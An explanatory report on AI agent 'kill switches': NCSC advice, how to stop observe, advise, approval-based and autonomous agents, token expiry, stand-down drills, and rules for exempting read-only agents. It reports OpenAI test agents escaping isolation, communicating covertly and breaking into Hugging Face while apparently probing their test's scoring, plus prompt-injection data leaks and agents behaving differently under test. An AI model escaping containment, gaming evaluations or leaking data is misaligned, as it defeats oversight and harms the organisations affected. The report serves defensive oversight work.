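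### The UK's advice on pulling the plug

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" and halt autonomous agent activity as soon as someone detects or reports an incident.

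Ending the agent's own processes may not be enough. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the NCSC advises that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models.

Cutting the link to the model doesn't require a complete list of agents. Any agent that depends on the link can no longer choose its next step, even if an employee installed it without telling the IT department. But an ordinary script that an agent has already started doesn't need a model, so it keeps running. Restricting network access stops the script from reaching other machines, though it could still delete files on the machine where it runs.

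It is unclear how far this advice extends to the lower tiers. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) explains that the NCSC first asks how much autonomy an agent needs, and expects stronger controls as the agent acts more freely. The advice on stopping an agent refers to autonomous activity. A company could reasonably argue that this excludes an agent that answers one question while the user waits. The argument is weaker for a read-only agent that searches files unsupervised overnight.

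The NCSC also advises against relying on the safety features built into a model. In a statement on recent incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that detection after the fact wouldn't be enough and called for real-time oversight and clear response plans.

### When the victim has to stop the agents

In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards, and meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way to communicate, set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They then reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

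*The Law of Stop* recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the software that scored their test.

Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but it didn't control OpenAI's servers and couldn't have stopped the agents from trying another target. If it had known whose agents they were, it could have called OpenAI, which controlled the servers. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to identify the source of their agents' activity. Any identifying label should come from network equipment that the agent can't alter, because an agent that has escaped its controls might remove a label it adds itself.

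The incident suggests that a company can be wrong about whether its agents are isolated, which matters when deciding what a stop has to cover. It is poor evidence of how an ordinary office assistant behaves, because it involved research systems and OpenAI says it didn't affect customer data or the operation of its products.

### Stopping an observe agent

To stop an observe agent, someone has to block its outbound requests, withdraw its access to data and end the session. If they suspect a leak, they should block the requests first, because that is how the data would leave.

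Suppose the version of the invoice agent that only lists overdue invoices has read a malicious email and is putting customers' names into web addresses. Ending the session stops that run. But the email is still in the inbox, and if the clerk opens a new session, the agent may read it again and resume the leak. Withdrawing the agent's credentials prevents this while someone removes the email.

The block also has to cover the machine that sends the data. If the data leaves through images in the agent's answer, the clerk's browser makes the request, so a block on the agent's server has no effect. Closing the answer on her screen or filtering traffic from the whole office would work better.

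A strictly read-only agent leaves no half-written records, so restarting it is fairly simple. The clerk may have to repeat her question.

### Stopping an advise agent

An advise agent needs the same cut-offs, but its advice remains in use after it stops, so the company also has to withdraw that advice and tell the people who relied on it.

Suppose the benefits office discovers at midday that its agent has been misreading the income rules. The agent has made 500 recommendations that morning. Officers have acted on 430, another 50 are waiting in their queues, and 20 are in draft letters. Halting the agent changes none of these. The office still has to remove the 50 from the queues, hold the 20 letters and tell officers which of the 430 decisions to re-examine. It may also have to tell the families, since someone whose payments have ended may need to appeal before a deadline.

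This is possible only if the office knows where the advice went. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* says the evidence responders need includes a log of an agent's outputs and where they spread. It recommends collecting this evidence before later changes obscure what happened. The office should therefore hide bad recommendations from officers without deleting them, because deletion may erase the pattern that would identify the other affected cases.

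A log won't show whether an officer copied a recommendation into her own email or repeated it in a meeting, so a notice should go to everyone who used the agent. The notice should also identify what to check, for example by listing case numbers and the misread rule. A warning that "some outputs may have been inaccurate" gives little help to an officer with a hundred cases.

### Stopping an act-with-approval agent

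The risk at this level is that people keep approving an agent's actions after the agent has stopped. If the invoice agent has put 400 reminders in an approval queue, ending its process leaves them there. A colleague who hasn't heard about the problem could then approve 50, and the mail system would send them.

Someone should therefore freeze the queue first, so that no approval takes effect. The freeze has to include actions that a clerk has approved but the software hasn't yet carried out. If she has approved 60 reminders and the mail system has sent 45, there is still time to cancel the other 15.

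What to do with a frozen queue depends on why it was frozen. If the alarm was false, the office can release the actions unchanged, unless a long freeze has made some approvals out of date. For example, a customer may have paid since the clerk approved the reminder, so the clerk would have to check it again. If the ledger was wrong, the office should cancel all the actions and have the agent rebuild the list from corrected data, because each reminder contains the old mistake.

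An observe agent still needs the cut-offs when the queue is frozen. It can read the ledger while it waits for approval, and it may be able to leak data through a web address without approval.

### Stopping an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent may have delegated work, scheduled more for later and left transactions half finished. By 1:40 a.m., the wholesaler's overnight purchasing agent could have asked another agent to negotiate with suppliers, set a standing order to run at 3:00, and sent the bank a $12,000 payment that it hasn't yet recorded in the ledger.

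If a manager ends only the main process, the second agent may still agree to a purchase, and the standing order will still run at 3:00. She also needs to disable the schedule, halt the second agent and cancel both agents' credentials. Monitoring software often restarts an agent after a crash, so she has to prevent it from restarting the main one.

Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or can still be stopped. If the bank completes the payment and nobody corrects the ledger, the restarted agent will find the bill marked unpaid and may pay it again. A unique reference number for each payment reduces this risk, because the bank can reject a second instruction with the same number.

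Halting immediately can be worse than finishing a step. If the agent is moving stock records from an old system to a new one, stopping halfway may leave some items in both systems and others in neither. The wholesaler could provide an orderly stop, which finishes the current record before halting, as well as an immediate one. But an orderly stop is safe only if the current step is harmless. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, that step may be the theft, and the wholesaler would do better to halt at once and repair the records afterwards.

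### Keys that still work

Some products stop less than their name suggests. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, describes a "kill switch" for AI agents in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then can't obtain new access tokens, the temporary keys it uses to access other systems, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless an administrator also revokes them.

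Okta doesn't give a token lifetime in its explanation, so take 60 minutes as an illustration. The invoice agent gets a token for the mail server at 8:58, starts sending mistaken reminders at 9:00 and has sent 60 by 9:20, when IT disables all three components. If nobody revokes the token or ends the agent's process, the agent can keep sending three emails a minute until 9:58:

further emails = 38 × 3 = 114

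The administrator's screen may show the agent as disabled throughout those 38 minutes. In the worst case, the agent gets a new token just before IT acts and can keep working for almost a full hour. A read-only agent with a working token could keep leaking data for just as long.

A five-minute token would limit the invoice agent to about 15 more emails. But the agent would have to request tokens much more often, and a brief fault in the server that issues them could interrupt its normal work. Revoking existing tokens is faster when it works, but some systems check only whether a token is genuine and unexpired, not whether the issuer has revoked it.

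Okta also says that unusual behaviour doesn't trigger the switch automatically. It advises customers who need a near-immediate response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff. Okta plans to add automatic triggers, but until then, the time taken to detect unusual behaviour and decide to use the switch adds to the delay.

DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* reports that the cybersecurity firm's product stops a running agent at a gateway, prevents it from starting again on selected machines and cuts off its access to the corporate network. CrowdStrike plans to add a way to end the agent on the device itself. A buyer should therefore ask which of the six halting points a product covers and what an agent can still do after the stop.

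### Testing with a stand-down drill

An organisation can check whether its stop works by running a stand-down drill. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* defines this as a test that an agent told to stand down can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. It recommends withholding system access from agents until they pass, and testing them while they work as a team. At Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be separate achieved something together that testing them one at a time could have missed.

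The wholesaler could run the drill on a copy of its purchasing system, with fake suppliers and a test bank account:

1. Start the main agent and its helpers, and let them begin several orders.
2. Use the stop without warning the staff who would have to respond, and record the time.
3. Try every token and password the agents held, and record when each stops working.
4. Check the logs of the bank, mail server and ordering system for later activity.
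5. Wait until the next scheduled job is due, to make sure that it doesn't start.
6. Restart the agents and look for duplicate or missing orders.

The checks in step 4 should use the receiving systems' records, because the agent's own dashboard may be wrong. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

For an observe agent, the drill could take a few minutes. A tester ends a session during a long search, then confirms that the agent can't open another file or send a web request. The drill for an advise agent must also check whether staff can find and withdraw a sample of its recommendations.

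A drill tests only the connections that exist that day, so if an administrator later gives the agent a new tool, the organisation needs to test at least that tool. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so the tester should rely on whether the credentials still work, not on whether the agent appears to obey.

### A stop wider than its target

In June 2026, a US government order aimed at some users of two AI models cut off all users of both. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that passed sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

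On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from all of them. American companies lost Fable 5 whether they used it to summarise documents or run payments. The defenders also lost the special version Anthropic had created for them.

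*The Law of Stop* uses the case to show that the technical ability to stop a model does not settle who should have the authority to order a stop, what evidence is enough, or whose judgment of the model's safety should count. Anthropic could cut off access, but it and the government disagreed on all three questions. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process.

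Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI barely cover staged returns. Without conditions for restarting, a precautionary stop meant to be short can last as long as the people in charge are worried.

A company can have the same problem on a smaller scale if ten of its agents share one account, because cancelling the account to stop one agent also stops the other nine. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, recommends dividing agents into small groups and giving each workload its own identity. An administrator can then revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

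*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that shutting down everything to stop one agent can do more damage than the incident. This is a good argument against a single company-wide switch. The article instead recommends knowing which credentials and network paths an agent can reach and being able to revoke access to one system at a time, which is also a way of stopping an agent.

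### Lost service, false alarms and misuse

The most obvious drawback of stopping an agent is that its work doesn't get done. IT Brew notes that a shutdown can disrupt critical services that depend on a model. A hospital that uses an agent to assign beds therefore needs another way to assign them before anyone stops the agent. An accounts office can go back to a spreadsheet if someone there still knows how to use it.

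ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish report on the views of the security company Check Point, gives software migrations and customer requests as examples of work that a stop can leave unfinished. Check Point would stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically. It thinks a more common problem is an agent that pursues its task too persistently, perhaps by deleting files in its way. In that case, it prefers to block the action and offer the agent a safe alternative.

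In Check Point's experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as they did with no protection. The company ran these tests in a research environment, not on a commercial product, and it has an interest in promoting the method. It still wants a kill switch as a last resort.

False alarms are another drawback of stopping an agent. Check Point warns that protections that interrupt work too readily can lead users to bypass them. An agent whose stop is bypassed may be more dangerous than one whose stop rarely fires. SC Media says that narrow detection rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones produce so many alerts about legitimate work that staff tire of them.

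People can also misuse a stop. An angry employee could halt the purchasing agent before a busy weekend, or a thief could halt an agent that watches for fraud and then empty an account. Requiring two people to approve every stop would make misuse harder but would delay the stop in a real emergency. A company could instead let one authorised person stop an agent immediately, record who did it and require a second person to approve the restart. CrowdStrike's product lets only authorised administrators use the stop control and logs each step.

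It also has to be clear which company has the authority to stop an agent. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should do it when the agent is part of a larger software product. The customer better understands the harm an interruption would cause, but the vendor may be the first to learn of a flaw. If the vendor can halt the agent without warning, the customer has to plan for that as it would for a power cut.

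### What a stop costs for a simple read-only agent

Stopping an agent that reads a few defined sources and answers one person causes little disruption. A clerk who asked it for a list of overdue invoices can check the ledger herself. She has no half-finished payments to trace, and a false alarm delays her by a few minutes. The firm still has to build, maintain and test the stop, although software that already lets it end sessions and cancel credentials provides much of what it needs.

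A low cost justifies stopping on weaker evidence. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm a stop would then prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, the benefit outweighs the cost when:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *H*

The amounts below are illustrative.

| Agent | Cost of stopping | Harm prevented if the alarm is genuine | Stop if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
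| Observe agent that lists invoices | £40 | £8,000 | 0.5% |
| Autonomous purchasing agent | £6,000 | £30,000 | 20% |

The firm should therefore halt the observe agent even if only one alarm in 100 is genuine, but it would want much stronger evidence to halt the purchasing agent. It still shouldn't accept 99 false alarms for every real one, because staff would probably start ignoring or bypassing the alarms. The calculation also assumes that the stop works in time. If the agent finishes in two seconds, a stop prevents almost nothing, as with the machines exempt from an emergency stop, and even a small cost may be too much.

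Stopping an agent can do harm even if the agent has read-only access. An agent that only reads network logs and warns staff about intruders changes no records, but halting it by mistake could leave the company exposed for a night. Stopping a simple summarising agent can also be disruptive if it shares an account with the agent that pays suppliers.

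## Where should the line for an exemption be drawn?

A stop for a simple read-only agent costs little, but that doesn't settle whether a rule should require one. A user could still turn off an exempt agent by closing the session, and an administrator could disable its account, as with any other software. The company wouldn't need a separate emergency control, someone on call to use it, or regular drills.

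### Five possible rules

The simplest rule exempts every agent without write permission. An administrator can apply it by reading a list of credentials, and two people who read the same list will reach the same answer. The rule also reflects a difference in risk. Gulf News points out that software that checks an invoice differs from software authorised to pay it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act through their users' accounts, would tighten certification as an agent moves from handling information to taking action, so permission to summarise messages wouldn't include permission to send them. But an agent without write permission can still leak data through a web request or lead an officer to refuse a loan, and this rule would exempt it.

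A narrower rule exempts only agents that meet all three of Gartner's observe conditions (read-only access, defined sources and private output). Agents that browse the open web or feed a shared dashboard would still need an emergency stop. A company that already uses Gartner's levels could adopt this rule easily. But an agent that reads an inbox or advises a benefits officer can meet all three conditions and still do harm.

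A company could also require a basic stop for every agent and a stronger one as autonomy rises. The basic stop would let an authorised person end a run and cut off the agent's access. Stronger versions would add circuit breakers, control over any helper agents, and drills. Nobody would have to prove an agent was harmless, and an agent that became more dangerous would already have a stop. According to ETN, the security company Check Point supports a basic stop for every agent. myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control*, an entry in a catalogue of security controls, calls for a way to halt agents immediately and does not limit it to any tier. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) scales testing in a similar way, with more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy.

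Daniel Popovski, a policy adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia, objects to what he calls a "big red button" mentality. He thinks it undermines accountability and that preventing agents from misbehaving matters more. A company that has given every agent a stop button may well think it has done enough. Requiring a stop for every agent would also include agents that finish before anyone could use it.

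Deciding by use, as the EU does, requires a stop where mistakes hurt people most, whatever the software's permissions. Singapore's framework also considers use, since the risk factors that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists from it include how much error a field can tolerate. But a list of uses misses powerful agents that do ordinary work, such as the wholesaler's purchasing agent. It also assumes that each agent has one use, when the same assistant might summarise a lunch menu and a job application in the same hour.

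A rule based on developer scale, like the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would give regulators only a few companies to inspect. Those companies can halt a dangerous model for all of their customers at once, which no customer can do. But a developer's size doesn't show what a particular agent can reach. TechTarget reports that the bill's revenue threshold would probably limit it to major developers and system builders, and suggests that other companies consider asking vendors for contract terms that would let them intervene.

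### The rules applied to six agents

The differences are easier to see on particular agents:

- The personal summariser reads one file that its user uploads, shows her a summary and finishes in a few seconds. It has no web access.
- The search assistant answers employees' questions from company mail and the web. It is read-only, and only the person who asked sees the answer.
- The credit-scoring adviser reads the records of people who apply for personal loans and recommends a decision to a loan officer.
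- The email agent sends messages after a clerk approves each one.
- The coding agent changes a company's software and puts the changes into use without waiting for approval.
- The monitor reads network logs all day. When it raises an alert, a second agent locks the employee account involved.

For the use rule, the table applies the EU's list of high-risk uses, and for developer scale it treats the AI Kill Switch Act as if it had passed. "Supplier only" means the company supplying the model must be able to stop it, if that company is large enough.

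| Agent | Exempt without write permission | Exempt if it meets the observe conditions | Basic stop for all | By use | By developer scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal summariser | Exempt | Exempt | Basic stop | Exempt | Supplier only |
| Search assistant | Exempt | Stop | Basic stop | Exempt | Supplier only |
| Credit-scoring adviser | Exempt | Exempt, if only the loan officer sees the score | Basic stop | Stop | Supplier only |
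| Email agent with approval | Stop | Stop | Basic stop and a way to freeze the queue | Exempt | Supplier only |
| Autonomous coding agent | Stop | Stop | Strongest stop | Exempt | Supplier only |
| Read-only monitor | Exempt | Stop | Stronger stop, as nobody approves its alerts | Exempt | Supplier only |

The rules conflict on all six. The developer-scale column has the same entry in every row, so a company can't use it to decide which of its own agents need a stop.

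The write-permission rule would wrongly exempt the search assistant, which has all three parts of the lethal trifecta and so can leak the company's mail. The observe conditions do require a stop, but only because the open web isn't a defined source. If the company turned off web access, the assistant would meet all three conditions and no longer need a stop, even though it might still leak data through images in its answers, as Copilot has.

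Stanford University's rules treat this kind of agent much as the write-permission rule does. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* names data theft as the main risk of personal assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it requires a tested kill switch only for systems in the highest of its three risk levels. It also lists kill switches under incident response, without naming a level. For personal assistants it relies on measures including training, a list of approved tools and a single login system. An administrator can probably use the login system to withdraw access to an assistant in one place, which is already part of a stop.

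The credit-scoring adviser gives the opposite result. It can meet the observe conditions if only the loan officer sees the score, although Gartner would put it at the advise level because it supports decisions. The use rule requires a stop because judging creditworthiness is on the EU's list. Requiring a stop is the better answer, since even an agent that only advises "can indirectly degrade human decisions", as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a scheme written at ExxonMobil. Stanford puts admissions screening and financial aid decisions in its highest level.

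Advisory agents can have controls other than a stop. Under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, an agent that can only analyse and recommend may still face limits on what it proposes. For example, a bank could block recommendations on loans above £20,000, so that an officer would have to assess those loans without the agent's view.

The use rule works poorly for the email and coding agents. The coding agent could delete a production database during routine maintenance, which the EU's list doesn't cover. The email agent has a clerk to check its messages, but it still needs a way to freeze the queue.

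The write-permission rule would exempt the monitor, even though its alerts can cause harm through the second agent. Suppose the monitor mistakes a software update for an attack and raises 300 false alerts, and the second agent locks out 300 employees. The monitor has changed nothing itself, and the second agent has acted within its permissions. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* avoids this problem by giving a group of agents the highest risk tier of any member. Halting the monitor would also stop the company from using it to detect real intruders, so it would be better to disconnect the two agents and send the alerts to a person.

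### How an agent changes tier without anyone deciding it

Any of these rules can give the right answer at first and the wrong one months later if the agent changes. Suppose the personal summariser changes as follows.

| Month | What changes | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| March | It can look up unfamiliar terms on the web | The vendor, in an update |
| May | It can read the department's shared drive | An IT administrator |
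| July | The whole team can see its answers in a shared history | The team's manager |
| September | Another agent reads the shared history and orders supplies from it | The purchasing team |

Each change is reasonable, and nobody gives the summariser write permission. Yet by September the summariser can leak the contents of the shared drive through a web request, and a mistake in one of its summaries can lead to a mistaken purchase order. The manager who turned on the shared history may not know about the purchasing team's agent, and the purchasing team may not know that the summariser can now read web pages.

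The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a similar process at an imagined company that checks its procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without question. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the procurement agent uses, and gains the agent's access to contracts and payments. That agent had far too much access from the start, but other agents could come to rely on a read-only agent's output just as easily.

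Some changes happen without anyone inside the company making them. Stanford Law School points out that agents select tools, ask for permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified at deployment. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) notes that the company supplying the underlying model can replace it on its own schedule, so an agent that passed its tests may soon be running on a different model.

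### Noticing the change

One remedy is to reclassify an agent whenever it changes. Stanford requires staff to classify every AI system before deployment and update the classification as the system's capabilities change. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* lists new integrations, changes in how the agent is deployed, and wider access to data as reasons to reassess. This works only if somebody notices the change and connects it with the agent's classification, which the IT administrator who opened the shared drive in May probably did not do.

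Narayanan and Nagaraj, who write about financial institutions, would automate much of this. Their software scans each agent's configuration files on a schedule and whenever someone edits them. It records the model, the tools, the agent's standing instructions and the other agents it depends on. If an agent fails its tests, the software uses this inventory to block it and every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running.

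A simulation shows that the method does what its designers intended, but not that it would work in a real bank. The method's main weakness is that it relies on developers to declare dependencies. If the purchasing team never declared that its agent reads the summariser's answers, the inventory would show the two as unconnected. The method also ensures that the number of tools alone can't raise an agent's risk tier. That is sensible for an agent with 20 harmless tools, but a single web tool can create an outbound channel, so a company would need to check for outbound channels separately.

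*Soei* (2026), a proposal for teams of coding agents, would automatically lower an agent's autonomy when its measured performance gets worse, for example after a model upgrade. An agent that only suggests code is already at the lowest level, so demoting it would mean suspending it, and a company would need a way to stop it.

Outbound channels need a separate test. A tester could put an invented customer name in one file and, in a second file, an instruction to send that name to a web server she controls. After asking the agent to summarise both files, she would look for the name in the server's records. She should try several versions of the instruction and open the answers in an ordinary browser, so that the test also covers images. If the name reaches her server, the agent has an outbound channel. If it doesn't, she has shown only that those attempts failed, so she should also check the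 network settings that are meant to block the traffic.

Permissions also need checking while the agent runs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that if software checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can keep using an old "allow" decision. In IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests that companies send agents' requests through a gateway that monitors for sudden jumps in activity or unusually large data transfers. In September, such a gateway might have shown the summariser fetching pages from sites it had never visited.

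None of this helps much unless someone is responsible for acting on the results. Gartner asks for clear ownership only at its highest level, but a read-only agent needs a named owner too. The owner should hear about every change to the agent's tools, data and audience, and other teams should need her agreement before building anything on its output. If she leaves the company and nobody replaces her, the agent should lose its exemption.

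### Who should classify and certify agents?

Several 2026 proposals leave classification to the organisation that runs the agent. Zheng and colleagues describe a two-step process at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent can technically do, which sets an upper limit. They then choose how much autonomy to allow, based on the possible harm, whether the agent's actions can be undone, and who would be accountable. A very capable agent can be limited to advising. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company has to redesign the agent or do without it.

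The process builds on a system of questionnaires and trained risk advisers that ExxonMobil had already used for two years to review other kinds of AI. These reviewers know which databases the agent will reach and how its users work, which an outsider would have to learn. They also work for a company that wants its projects to succeed, so an agent's developers shouldn't decide whether it can go without an emergency stop.

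The best-known proposal for outside certification is the "autonomy certificate", part of the five-level scheme that Feng and colleagues first circulated in June 2025. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and working environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

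To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning arguments and evidence that the agent acts at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If someone later gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a different environment, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though a minor change could go through a faster review. The summariser would have needed a review in March, when it gained access to the web.

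Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a group of tasks without any help. If it passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the tester adds the kind of help a user gives at level 4, then level 3, and so on until it passes. With a pass mark of 80%, an agent that scored 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice from a user would be at level 3.

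This method could give an unreliable agent too low a level. An agent that never asks for help and does its work badly will need a lot of help to reach the pass mark, so the test will rate it as having little autonomy, even though the company might leave it running unsupervised all night. A certificate also wouldn't establish that an agent can do without a stop, because it measures how much the agent involves its user. The search assistant, which waits for a question each time, could hold a low-level certificate while reading all of the company's mail.

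Withdrawing a certificate is another problem. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) examines a design in which outside auditors license agents and a platform continually compares each agent's behaviour with its certificate. It finds no formal procedure for renewing a certificate after unusual behaviour, revoking one in an emergency, or deciding what an agent may do while its certificate is suspended. Without these procedures, a certified agent could keep working for days after it stopped qualifying for its certificate.

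It would make sense for an outside body to test a product once for all its buyers, including whether it has hidden outbound channels and whether its stop works. The company that uses the product would still have to judge its own data, users and connections, because an outside body would not know, for example, that the purchasing team had started to rely on the summariser.

### A conditional exemption

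None of the five rules would exempt the right agents. A better exemption would combine parts of several, although none of the frameworks above proposes it in this form. An agent could go without a dedicated emergency stop only if it met all four of these conditions:

- it has no outbound channel, including web requests, images in its answers and links to other agents;
- its output has no material influence on decisions about other people;
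- its task ends by itself, sooner than anyone could react, and nothing starts the next one automatically;
- a stop would add nothing to the ordinary ways of withdrawing access.

Write permission isn't on the list because the first condition covers most of it. An agent that can send a message or change a shared record can move information out.

The wording of the second condition comes from the EU AI Act, and the condition would rule out an exemption for the credit-scoring adviser. It also limits who may use an exempt agent. A summariser might be exempt when an engineer uses it on technical manuals but not when a benefits officer uses it on claims, even though the software and permissions are identical.

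The third condition deals with agents that don't finish. An isolated agent that only reads can still get stuck in a loop, run up a large bill and slow down a database that others need. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe "sponge attacks", which deliberately use up computing power, memory or requests to other software. A time limit could satisfy the condition, as long as it works outside the agent's control.

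The fourth condition is based on the machinery rules, which exempt a machine if an emergency stop wouldn't lessen the risk. The condition applies to all copies of the agent together. If 5,000 employees use the summariser and an update makes it misread every table, an administrator must be able to suspend it for all of them at once. If she had to close the accounts one at a time, a dedicated stop would lessen the risk. The same is true if old access tokens keep working after she disables the agent, or if the only account she can disable also runs the payroll.

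The personal summariser is the only one of the six agents that can qualify for an exemption. The search assistant, email agent and coding agent all have outbound channels. The monitor runs all day and sends its alerts to another agent. The summariser qualifies only in its January form, because the web access it gained in March would have ended its exemption.

An exemption this narrow has a rough precedent in the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. The framework scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve properties, including memory, the sensitivity of its data and the ways data can leave. An agent stays in the bottom tier only if it scores 1 on every property, and the example controls include a kill switch from the middle tier up. None of the framework's seven example agents is in the bottom tier. One, an assistant that answers questions from internal documents, is in the middle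 tier because it remembers the current session and may read confidential material.

The examples also show how easily scoring can go wrong. The framework describes transaction agents as able to carry out payments, and its scale gives full authority over transactions a 3. Yet its example gives the transaction agent a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. A 3 would have put that agent in the top tier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana, who wrote the framework, acknowledge that scoring is subjective. A short list of conditions leaves less room for such mistakes, but reviewers could still disagree about what counts as material influence.

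### Would a stop on every agent be simpler?

The obvious objection to this exemption is that proving an agent doesn't need a stop may take more work than fitting one. Suppose a company has 200 read-only agents, each of which changes four times a year, and a review of the four conditions takes three hours:

hours of review each year = 200 × 4 × 3 = 2,400

If the agents run on a shared platform, the company might instead spend 400 hours building one stop that can halt any of them, and 15 minutes testing it after each change:

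hours in the first year = 400 + (200 × 4 × 0.25) = 600

In later years the stop would need only 200 hours. These figures are illustrative, and they exaggerate the saving, because the company should test for outbound channels anyway. If two of the three hours go on checks it needs in either case, the exemption adds 800 hours a year, which is still more than the universal stop would take.

Companies can also buy such a stop. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a product that, according to its vendor, shuts down a single agent without affecting the others, links every agent to an accountable person and records who used the control. The vendor would benefit if every company believed it needed a stop, and a product announcement doesn't show that the product works or is cheap.

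The objection is right for a company with many agents on one platform. Such a company should give every agent a basic stop and have its reviewers spend their time on narrowing the agents' access and improving detection. The summariser would also still have a stop in September, after four people had changed it without consulting each other.

The case for a separate stop is weaker for a dentist's office whose only agent summarises supplier brochures. The office has no platform on which to share the cost, and a separate stop would do nothing that closing the program doesn't. The vendor might also offer no way to halt one customer's agent without halting everyone's. A law that required a separate stop in such cases would add cost without reducing harm.

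If a universal rule accepts closing the session and disabling the account as a basic stop wherever those steps are enough, it differs little from the exemption. The summariser would then need the same controls under either. But when something changes, the exemption requires the company to show again that the agent meets all four conditions, or to fit a stop, while the universal rule requires it only to check that the existing stop still works.
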